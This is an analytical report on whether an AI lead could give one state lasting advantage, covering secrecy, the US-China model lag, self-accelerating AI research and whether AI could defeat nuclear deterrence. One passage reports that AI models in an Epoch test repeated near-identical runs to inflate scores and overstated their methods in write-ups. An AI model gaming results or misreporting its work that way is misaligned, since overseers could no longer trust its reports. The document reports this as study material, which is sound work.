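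Theft helped the Soviet Union copy the American atomic bomb, but the copy still took about four years. *Lock Down the Labs* recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, while Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never have secrets. American physicists eventually stopped publishing on fission. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that they had stopped, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before the Americans tested it. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949. Weeks earlier, American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

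Historians usually say that spying on the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took four years to make a bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build a reactor to produce plutonium. Similarly, a state that stole a training method would still need the compute to use it.

### Methods that need scale

Some methods are hard to discover without large experiments. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between making a model bigger and training it on more data. They had worked with small models, and their rule put too much compute into size. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the two rules give similar results at the sizes OpenAI tested and diverge at larger ones. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would have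 had little reason to suspect a mistake.

Other methods are easy to copy but bring larger gains to the state with more compute. *Origin* compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network design that they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amount of compute developers typically used in 2017, the transformer's estimated advantage was about 77-fold.

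The switch to transformers and the corrected rule account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that *Origin* could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If future progress is as concentrated, A has only a few important secrets to guard, but a single leak could give away years of work. These findings rely on a large extrapolation, because the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while leading models have had hundreds of billions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

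AI may also make discovery depend on compute. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some codes. They estimate that one promising but unlikely idea from a team of human experts might cost a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so an effort can make sense even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success.

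Suppose A and B both search this way and A has four times the compute. A makes four times as many attempts a day, so B takes about four times as long on average to find the same answer. A discovery that takes A three months would take B a year, so A would have nine months of sole use if it kept the discovery secret instead of publishing it. But automated search also helps B, which can replace scarce experts with machines. Generous and colleagues expect other countries to hide their own breakthroughs, so A could not assume that it was first.

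### Multiplying the two leads

At the end of the third year in the earlier hardware example, A had four times as much compute as B. Now suppose that A's methods improve at a steady rate and that each one reaches B after a fixed delay. A's lead in effective compute is then

total advantage = hardware ratio × (yearly gain in efficiency)^(delay in years)

If efficiency triples each year and ideas take six months to reach B, A's methods are 1.7 times as efficient as B's and its total advantage is about sevenfold. If ideas take 24 months, A's methods are nine times as efficient and its total advantage is 36-fold.

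The actual rate may be faster than tripling each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates yearly gains of four to eight times, depending on the models and the measurement method, although its uncertainty ranges run from no gain to tenfold. The table applies three rates to the same hardware ratio of four.

| Delay before ideas reach B | Efficiency triples each year | Rises fourfold | Rises eightfold |
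|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 6.9 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| 24 months | 36 | 64 | 256 |

Hardware makes up most of A's advantage when the delay is short, and the rate of progress hardly matters. If the delay is two years, secrecy contributes more than hardware, and the result depends heavily on the rate of progress, which nobody has measured well.

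The figures in the bottom row are probably too high, because B would also do its own research. If B's researchers keep pace on half of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the other half arrives late, a 24-month delay has the effect of a 12-month one. A's advantage at tripling then falls from 36 to 12.

Recent delays in AI have been short. A four-month delay, like the one between o1 and DeepSeek's version, would give A an advantage of 5.8 assuming tripling. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones overall. Chinese developers have far less compute, so they must be learning good methods quickly or discovering them independently. A delay of 24 months would therefore require much tighter secrecy than American companies have managed so far.

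### What secrecy costs the leader

Secrecy slows research by keeping apart people who could help one another. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans, which found that important innovations in materials were discovered less than half as fast on average when several human connections separated the people who knew the necessary concepts. In some cases the delay was more than a decade. Classified programmes create this separation on purpose by showing each person only what they need to know. AI systems that can read everything might restore the missing connections, but a spy who gained access to one could take far more.

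Vetting also reduces the number of researchers who can do the work. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and the NSA's proposed rules would force the companies to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work once the government classified it. The other source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of cryptography research because of the pause. If China's laboratories kept working in that field during the pause, the delay would erase most of a 90-day lead.

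Secret research also gets less checking. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that people come to trust a code after it survives repeated attempts to break it, so defenders need researchers to keep attacking it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on such research could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Soghoian worries that companies without solid information will rush to replace their encryption, which would cost more and cause more failures than a planned change. The case for withholding research is that a published attack would help criminals and foreign spies before most organisations had switched to safer codes. That case is stronger for an attack on systems in use than for a better way to train AI, which doesn't directly endanger anyone's encryption.

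Secrecy helps A only if it slows B more than it slows A. Suppose both states triple their efficiency every year while they share ideas, and A starts with four times as much compute. Secrecy cuts A's yearly gain to 2.5 times, and losing A's ideas cuts B's to 2 times. After two years, A's overall advantage has grown from 4 times to about 6.3 times. If B has strong researchers of its own and its yearly gain falls only to 2.8 times, A's advantage shrinks to about 3.2 times. A can limit its loss by reading whatever B still publishes, until B classifies its research as well.

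## Does a lead grow or shrink with time?

If state A gets ahead through better chips and secret methods, its lead may stay the same, grow or disappear. The outcome depends on how much AI progress speeds up further progress and how easily state B can follow. The lag between American and Chinese models is the best evidence of how such leads have behaved so far.

### How far apart the best models are

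The usual way to estimate China's lag is to find when an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model. If a Chinese developer releases a model in November that matches an American one from May, the lag is six months. No single test covers everything, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In January 2026, Epoch calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

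The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests instead of relying on published scores. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Other trackers compare scores on a given date. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A model from the Chinese company Zhipu had just topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming work over many steps. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the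 gap at about 3%. But seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation.

A small percentage gap and a long lag can both be correct, because a shortfall of 3% may take many months to close on a test where the leading models all score above 90%. The lag also jumps when an American company releases a better model, then shrinks until the next release. Since China Daily's report, Anthropic and OpenAI have released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. One of Reuters' sources cited 90 days and Ahmed warned of nine months, so the lag in late 2026 is probably between three and nine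 months, close to where it has been since 2023.

These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one. If the American company uses a private model three months ahead of its public one, and the Chinese developer has no better private model, the true lag is nine months. If the Chinese developer also has a private model, four months ahead of its public one, the lag is five months. Counting private models can also change the apparent rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models fit a steady pace apart from one jump, but that its internal models make an acceleration hard to deny.

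### How AI research could speed itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Weaker AI can start the same process by helping people build its successor. The leading developer has better AI to help it, so its lead may compound. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this feedback would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

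Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip-production loop, AI helps build and run more factories, which produce more chips.

The loops run at different speeds. Ord estimates AI could redesign a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method for pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. The software loop would therefore probably speed up first, which favours the state that already has the most compute and the best models. The chip production loop favours a state that can build factories and power stations quickly, and China could do well in it if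 it has enough time.

Many models of this feedback use one equation:

rate of improvement = k × capability^r

Here k is a constant that sets the speed, and r measures how strongly present capability helps further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date. Nobody in the field expects capability to become infinite, but the curve may still fit well for a while.

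Ord shows how the value of r follows from a standard economic model of research. When AI does all the work and the amount of compute stays fixed,

r = 1 + λ − β

The first quantity, λ, measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The second, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and progress is slower than exponential. Modest errors in either number can therefore change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments to settle it.

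### Two states six months apart

Suppose B follows the same path as A, six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, A is always one doubling ahead, so it stays twice as capable as B.

Now suppose r is 2. Capability is then inversely proportional to the time remaining before the finite date at which the equation gives infinity. When A has R months remaining, B has R + 6, so

A ÷ B = (R + 6) ÷ R = 1 + 6/R

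| A's months remaining (R) | A ÷ B, steady exponential | A ÷ B, growth towards a finite date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |

With two years remaining, A's advantage is smaller than in the exponential case, and B might reasonably think the race is close. Most of the growth in A's advantage comes in the last few months, even though B has made no mistakes and is still only six months behind. The figures depend heavily on r. One month before the end, A's advantage is about 2.6 if r is 3 and 49 if r is 1.5.

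When the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, the same lag matters less over time. If r is one half, capability grows with the square of time. A state that starts from almost nothing, six months before its rival does the same, is four times as capable as the rival after 12 months but only 1.2 times as capable after 60.

Physical limits stop the ratio from going to infinity. Ord's main point is that an AI system cannot build its successor instantly. He calls the time for one turn of the feedback loop the generation time. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, making chips and training models takes time. If the generation time can never fall below, say, a week, only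 finitely many turns fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each turn adds.

Ord thinks that in one likely course, growth accelerates until the loop can't get any shorter, continues as a fast exponential, and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Chips, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data might set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself.

A ceiling lets B catch up. Suppose A follows the r = 2 path in the table and hits a ceiling when it has one month remaining and is seven times as capable as B. B keeps improving, so the ratio falls to six after one month, five after two, and one after six. A minimum generation time helps B less. If both states end up doubling their capability every month, a six-month lag makes A 64 times as capable as B, and that ratio holds until A nears a ceiling.

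### What slows a leader down

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does everything else instantly, the project takes half as long, and cleverer AI cannot shorten it further unless it needs fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace compute, using data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. They found that the two can replace each other in one version of their model, but that each is of little use without the other in a version that accounts for the growing size of leading AI models.

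A shortage of compute would slow A's software loop but wouldn't necessarily help B, which has even fewer chips for its experiments. B gains only if it can build or buy chips faster.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that believers in an intelligence explosion have too little evidence for their strong assumption that growth will stay fast for a long time. Ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points to games such as chess, where exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

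Ord uses the chess example to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This argument applies equally to claims of explosive growth, and it makes "twice as capable" less precise than it sounds. Thorstad's point about harder ideas still holds, because β can be large enough to keep r below 1. If A reaches that stage first, B can catch up while A makes slow progress. Wu (2022) makes a similar argument in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*.

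Following also usually takes fewer resources than leading, because B can skip the methods that A tried and rejected. This may be why Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of American ones despite having far less compute. If every lead compounded quickly, the lag would have grown steadily since 2023. But AI did little AI research for most of that period, so the record is weak evidence about what happens once AI does more.

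### How much research AI already does

AI is already good at research tasks with a clear score. The company Prime Intellect asked AI models to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, a problem dozens of people had worked on for months. The models had up to eight days and machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record, according to Build Fast with AI (2026).

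AIs have done less well on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to improve a model after pretraining. Human researchers had recently published a good one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen the paper. Each AI had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

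On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. A laboratory that relied on such work would need people to check all of it.

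Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 started building the method but stopped after several failed experiments. AI therefore still has difficulty carrying out an idea, even when it doesn't have to come up with it.

Other work finds a similar divide. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published newer tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast progress that is becoming harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities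 are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own real work, and Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

AI that cannot finish a project alone can still help people finish theirs faster. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model after pretraining, following a fairly loose instruction. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude can do the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

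The strongest evidence of a feedback loop comes from a METR report, published on 5 November, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration.

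Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration can also have a simpler cause than a loop, since a single good invention can raise the pace for a time. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models such as o1.

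Forecasts differ just as widely. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and does almost all of it by the end of that year. Wiblin (2026) reports from a July interview that Ord thinks AI research probably won't set off an explosion, but still finds one credible. Ord's paper also explains that early data cannot settle the matter, because monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming but consistent with a curve that never reaches infinity.

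The gap between two states changes if one of them doubles its pace. Suppose A starts six months ahead and both double their capability every six months. AI then doubles A's pace. The table shows their positions a year later.

| B's response | A ÷ B | B's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 2 | 3 months |
| Doubles its pace six months after A | 4 | 6 months |
| Never speeds up | 8 | 9 months |

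If B never speeds up, its lag grows by only half, from six months to nine, while A's advantage grows fourfold, from two to eight. Someone who tracked only the lag would badly underestimate the change. Chinese developers also use AI in their research, so the first two rows look more realistic as long as both sides have comparable tools. The last row is more likely if A keeps its best research models secret and B cannot build similar ones.

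### The lag and the length of the rapid phase

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a lead should be compared with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, either could happen.

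Suppose capability grows a thousandfold during the rapid phase, at a steady exponential rate, and B is six months behind A. If the phase lasts five years, A is never more than about twice as capable as B. If it lasts two years, A is at most 5.6 times as capable, and if it lasts one year, 32 times. If it lasts three months, A finishes three months before B starts. A is then a thousand times as capable as B for those three months, and B closes the gap over the next three if A has reached a ceiling.

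The speed-up that METR reported is well short of this. If capability had been doubling every six months, twice the pace would mean doubling every three. A thousandfold gain would then take about 30 months, and a rival six months behind would have a quarter of the leader's capability. With a tenfold speed-up, which Ord regards as dangerous even without any explosion, the same gain would take six months, so a six-month lag would cover the entire rapid phase.

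Bostrom also thought the first project could extend its lead, because a rival that learned of a better approach would still need time to switch to it. Wu replies that rivals may make discoveries of their own, and that the leader may not even know about a secret competitor. A lead must also last long enough for the leader to use it. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics raise a similar doubt, pointing out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Germany in 1938, but the United States did not test an atomic bomb until July 1945.

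## Could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

To escape retaliation, state A would have to turn its AI lead into satellites, missiles, software and interceptors that work against state B's nuclear forces. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out three ways to escape retaliation. A could destroy B's weapons in a disarming first strike, disable the command and communications networks B needs to order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop whatever B launches.

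An attacker would probably combine all three. Jamming and hacking could delay B's launch order while missiles hit its silos, and interceptors could then stop the few weapons that survived. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that such an attack could become practical in the 2030s, two to five years after one state gains a large enough AI lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold unless AI advances very fast. The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that it will hold. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that B would have many ways to restore its deterrent, even without advanced AI.

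A surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest. A already knows where B's silos, bomber bases and submarine ports are, and Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. A would have to search only for the submarines at sea. In a crisis, B would send out more submarines and disperse its launchers, making the search much harder.

### Submarines

One missile submarine can carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, so A would have to find every submarine. Seawater absorbs radar waves, and ocean noise masks the faint sounds of a modern submarine. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

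The US Navy has come close to solving this problem before. From the late 1960s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The Americans laid underwater microphones there and sent submarines and aircraft to follow up each detection. When longer-range missiles let the Soviet submarines stay near home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped undersea cables. A commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later recalled, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Submarines have since become much quieter, and Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability against both Russia and China.

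AI could help find submarines by filtering out noise and combining faint readings from many kinds of sensor, which is called sensor fusion. But each kind of sensor has physical limits. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, but mainly when it is moving fast or close to the surface. Satellite lasers can reach about 200 metres down, but not through cloud or ice. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. In 2017 Chinese researchers developed a very sensitive magnetic detector, but its range is about six kilometres, so it is useful only to someone who already knows roughly where the submarine is.

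A would also have to track each submarine until the moment of attack. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres half an hour after A last located it. A one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a submarine within about 3.6 kilometres, so a few would cover that area. After a day without contact, the area would be about 180,000 square kilometres, and A would need more than 4,000 depth charges, compared with about 600 warheads in China's entire arsenal in 2025.

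Underwater drones could follow submarines continuously, and AI would make the drones better at operating alone. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that small vehicles have little power and that radio barely works underwater. Watching even the narrow passages that Chinese and British submarines must use would take so many sensors that A would also need advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

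Edward Geist of RAND, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* Fearon draws on, goes further. He argues from theoretical computer science that no computer, however good, could solve the sensor fusion problem well enough for a disarming strike, and that B could make the problem harder with decoys, such as recordings of a submarine played through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy is reluctant to go that far. A problem that is intractable in its hardest cases can still have good approximate solutions in ordinary ones, so the computational argument alone does not rule out a disarming strike. Missing information is a firmer limit, because no amount of computing can recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

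American submarines disperse across the deep Atlantic and Pacific, while Chinese and Russian ones tend to stay in protected waters near home, where the search area is smaller but hostile ships and aircraft can attack the searchers. In a 2025 study that both sides of the debate cite, Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Pimpale responds that this forecast may not hold if only one side has AI that can do many years of research in a few. Even so, Pimpale estimates that a state with such AI would need two to four years to build a network that could find submarines reliably, and considers mass production of the sensors a bigger uncertainty than the science.

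### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. These trucks are easier to find than submarines because radar and cameras can detect them from space. According to Pimpale, radar satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, which gives crews time to move between shelters. The United States plans to launch the first satellites in 2028 for a system that would track moving vehicles continuously, and China is working on a similar one.

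AI would make these images more useful. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can read. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system to recognise them. AI would also narrow the area where a launcher might be, so A would need fewer warheads to destroy it.

Horowitz stresses the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it. Suppose the truck carrying the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour. If A's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile takes 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. A therefore needs fast missiles as well as good satellites, and it has to keep sending the missiles the truck's new position until just before impact.

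B's best countermeasures are cheap. It can cover remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and lay cloth over the mesh to block cameras. Pimpale thinks B could put up these covers within weeks or months, without advanced AI. B can also build decoy trucks, and in a crisis it could shoot down some of the satellites.

A could respond with satellite lasers that detect exhaust fumes leaking through the mesh, and B could then seal the tunnels or run its trucks on electricity. The launchers might survive, but they would be confined to an expensive network of tunnels rather than free to use any road in the country. The United States considered similar shelters for its MX missile and abandoned them in the 1980s. B would also have to finish the first covers before A's satellites were ready, or its trucks would be exposed.

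### Silos and launch on warning

Satellites can photograph missile silos, so concealment can't protect them. Silos rely instead on thick concrete and on missiles that can launch within minutes. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that new technology is weakening states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent".

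Silos have become more vulnerable mainly because missiles have become more accurate. Lieber and Press noted that several countries had short- and medium-range missiles that land within 50 metres of the target half the time, although no intercontinental missile was yet that accurate. According to Pimpale, a five-kiloton warhead with that accuracy could destroy a hardened silo. If the error fell to between 10 and 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough.

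Smaller warheads would also lower the political barrier to an attack. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions at American missile silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people at once and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. Pimpale thinks very small warheads could reduce deaths from an entire first strike to tens of thousands. AI could improve the guidance software, but an AI lead may not matter much here. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, Lieber and Press say the technology that improved accuracy is within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan.

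B can still save its silo-based missiles by launching them before A's warheads arrive, a policy called launch on warning. After sensors detect an attack, B's leaders must receive the data, decide whether to believe it, and send a launch order. The missiles must then fly clear of their silos. A missile fired from the United States takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia or China. One fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could reach most targets in about 10 minutes.

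In 2006 Lieber and Press worked out how the United States might destroy Russia's forces in this way. They calculated that hitting 799 aimpoints would take 2,890 warheads, nearly five times the number China had in 2025. They assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. Since then Russia and China have improved their warning systems and moved towards launch on warning. Russia had six of ten planned warning satellites in orbit when Pimpale wrote in 2026.

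None of this depends much on AI, and Pimpale calls it the most mature part of the plan. The difficulty is secrecy, because A would have to move many submarines close to B's coast and coordinate them with bombers and land-based missiles over several months. If B noticed, it could disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea. B's reliance on quick launches also creates a risk of launching in response to a false alarm. In 1980 the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a false warning that hundreds of missiles were on their way. The correction came a minute before he planned to call the president.

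### The arithmetic of certainty

A first strike needs a very high chance of success against every target. Suppose B has 10 submarines at sea and A destroys each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.95^10, or 60%. If B also has 100 mobile launchers and A destroys each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that no launcher survives is 37%. The chance that both attacks succeed completely is 22%.

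| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

For a 99% chance of destroying all 110 weapons, A could afford to miss only about once in 11,000 attempts.

These figures change if one fault can affect many targets at once. Suppose A's tracking system has a 95% chance of locating all 10 submarines and a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it miss them all. Each submarine still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 60% to 95%. A failed attack is far worse for A, however, because it leaves all 10 submarines instead of the one that usually survives when misses are independent. If A is only 90% sure that B has not fooled its sensors with a new kind of decoy, better missiles cannot raise A's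 confidence in the whole attack above 90%.

Fearon's main objection is that A could not know these probabilities. A could test a missile many times, but it could never rehearse a simultaneous attack on real submarines, trucks and silos while their owner tried to deceive it. AI could run better simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions nobody could check. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty, and would then risk a nuclear war on it.

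The argument is strong against a leader who needs near-certainty, but weaker against one who is willing to accept some damage. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons is almost useless, because the other 10% could still devastate the attacker. American governments have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, under which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a rival had 600 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30, and one that destroyed 99% would leave six. Whether either outcome would tempt a leader to strike depends on the stakes and on how many of the remaining warheads missile defence could intercept.

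### Command and communications

A could also try to stop B from ordering retaliation. Lalwani says the American network for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and might survive a direct nuclear hit, so finding them would not help A much.

Pimpale considers the links to submarines more exposed. The United States sends orders to them by very-low-frequency radio, which reaches a short way into seawater. The transmitters on land are large and easy to hit. Aircraft can take over, but their signal has about a ninth of the power, so A could jam it with its own transmitters. The United States stopped keeping these aircraft constantly in the air in 1991, so a surprise attack might catch them on the ground. Buried cables to silos are harder to cut, especially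 if B lays many spares.

AI could help A most by finding flaws in the software that runs these networks. Much of this software is old and probably has many, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find such flaws. Many nuclear systems are not connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by spreading to computers that were also offline. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and the hardest to assess.

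A would face the same testing problem as in a first strike. It would have to practise on a model of B's network, which would be only as accurate as A's intelligence about it. If A tested on the real network, B might discover the intrusion, repair the flaw and treat the attempt as the start of a war. B could use AI to search for flaws too.

Fearon suggests protecting orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A truly random code that B uses only once is safe from any advance in mathematics or computing, as long as A does not steal a copy. Such codes would give some protection against discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, although neither company has said those weaknesses affect nuclear communications.

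Even a successful attack on B's command would probably only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system can transfer launch authority if an attack kills the country's leaders. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay a launch by about 10 minutes, and agrees that this alone is unlikely to prevent retaliation. The delay could still matter if A's missiles were already on their way to B's silos. Killing B's leaders would also remove the people who could surrender.

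### Missile defence

A long-range missile flies in three stages, and interceptors can attack it in each. During the first few minutes, its engine burns brightly and its warheads are still together, but the interceptor has to be close to the launch site. The missile then releases its warheads and decoys, which coast through space for about 20 minutes. They follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter ones. In the last half minute, the atmosphere separates the decoys from the warheads, but by then each defensive battery can protect only a small area.

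The United States has 44 interceptors designed to hit warheads in space, each with about a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead and they succeeded or failed independently, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each warhead. It would have enough interceptors for 11 warheads, and a 63% chance of stopping all 11. A single submarine could launch more than 100 warheads. Russia's system protects only Moscow, and China has no known nationwide defence.

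The American government's planned Golden Dome system would add interceptors in orbit. It was still under development in 2026, and the government had not said how many interceptors the system would include. In the 2025 interview, Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Missile defence matters most to Pimpale's plan because it makes up for failures in the other parts. Suppose a first strike leaves B with six warheads and A has a 90% chance of stopping each one. A then has a 53% chance of stopping all six. If B has 30 warheads left, A's chance of stopping them all falls to 4%, but on average only three would get through. A state that wanted only to limit damage might accept that, but one that demanded complete safety would not.

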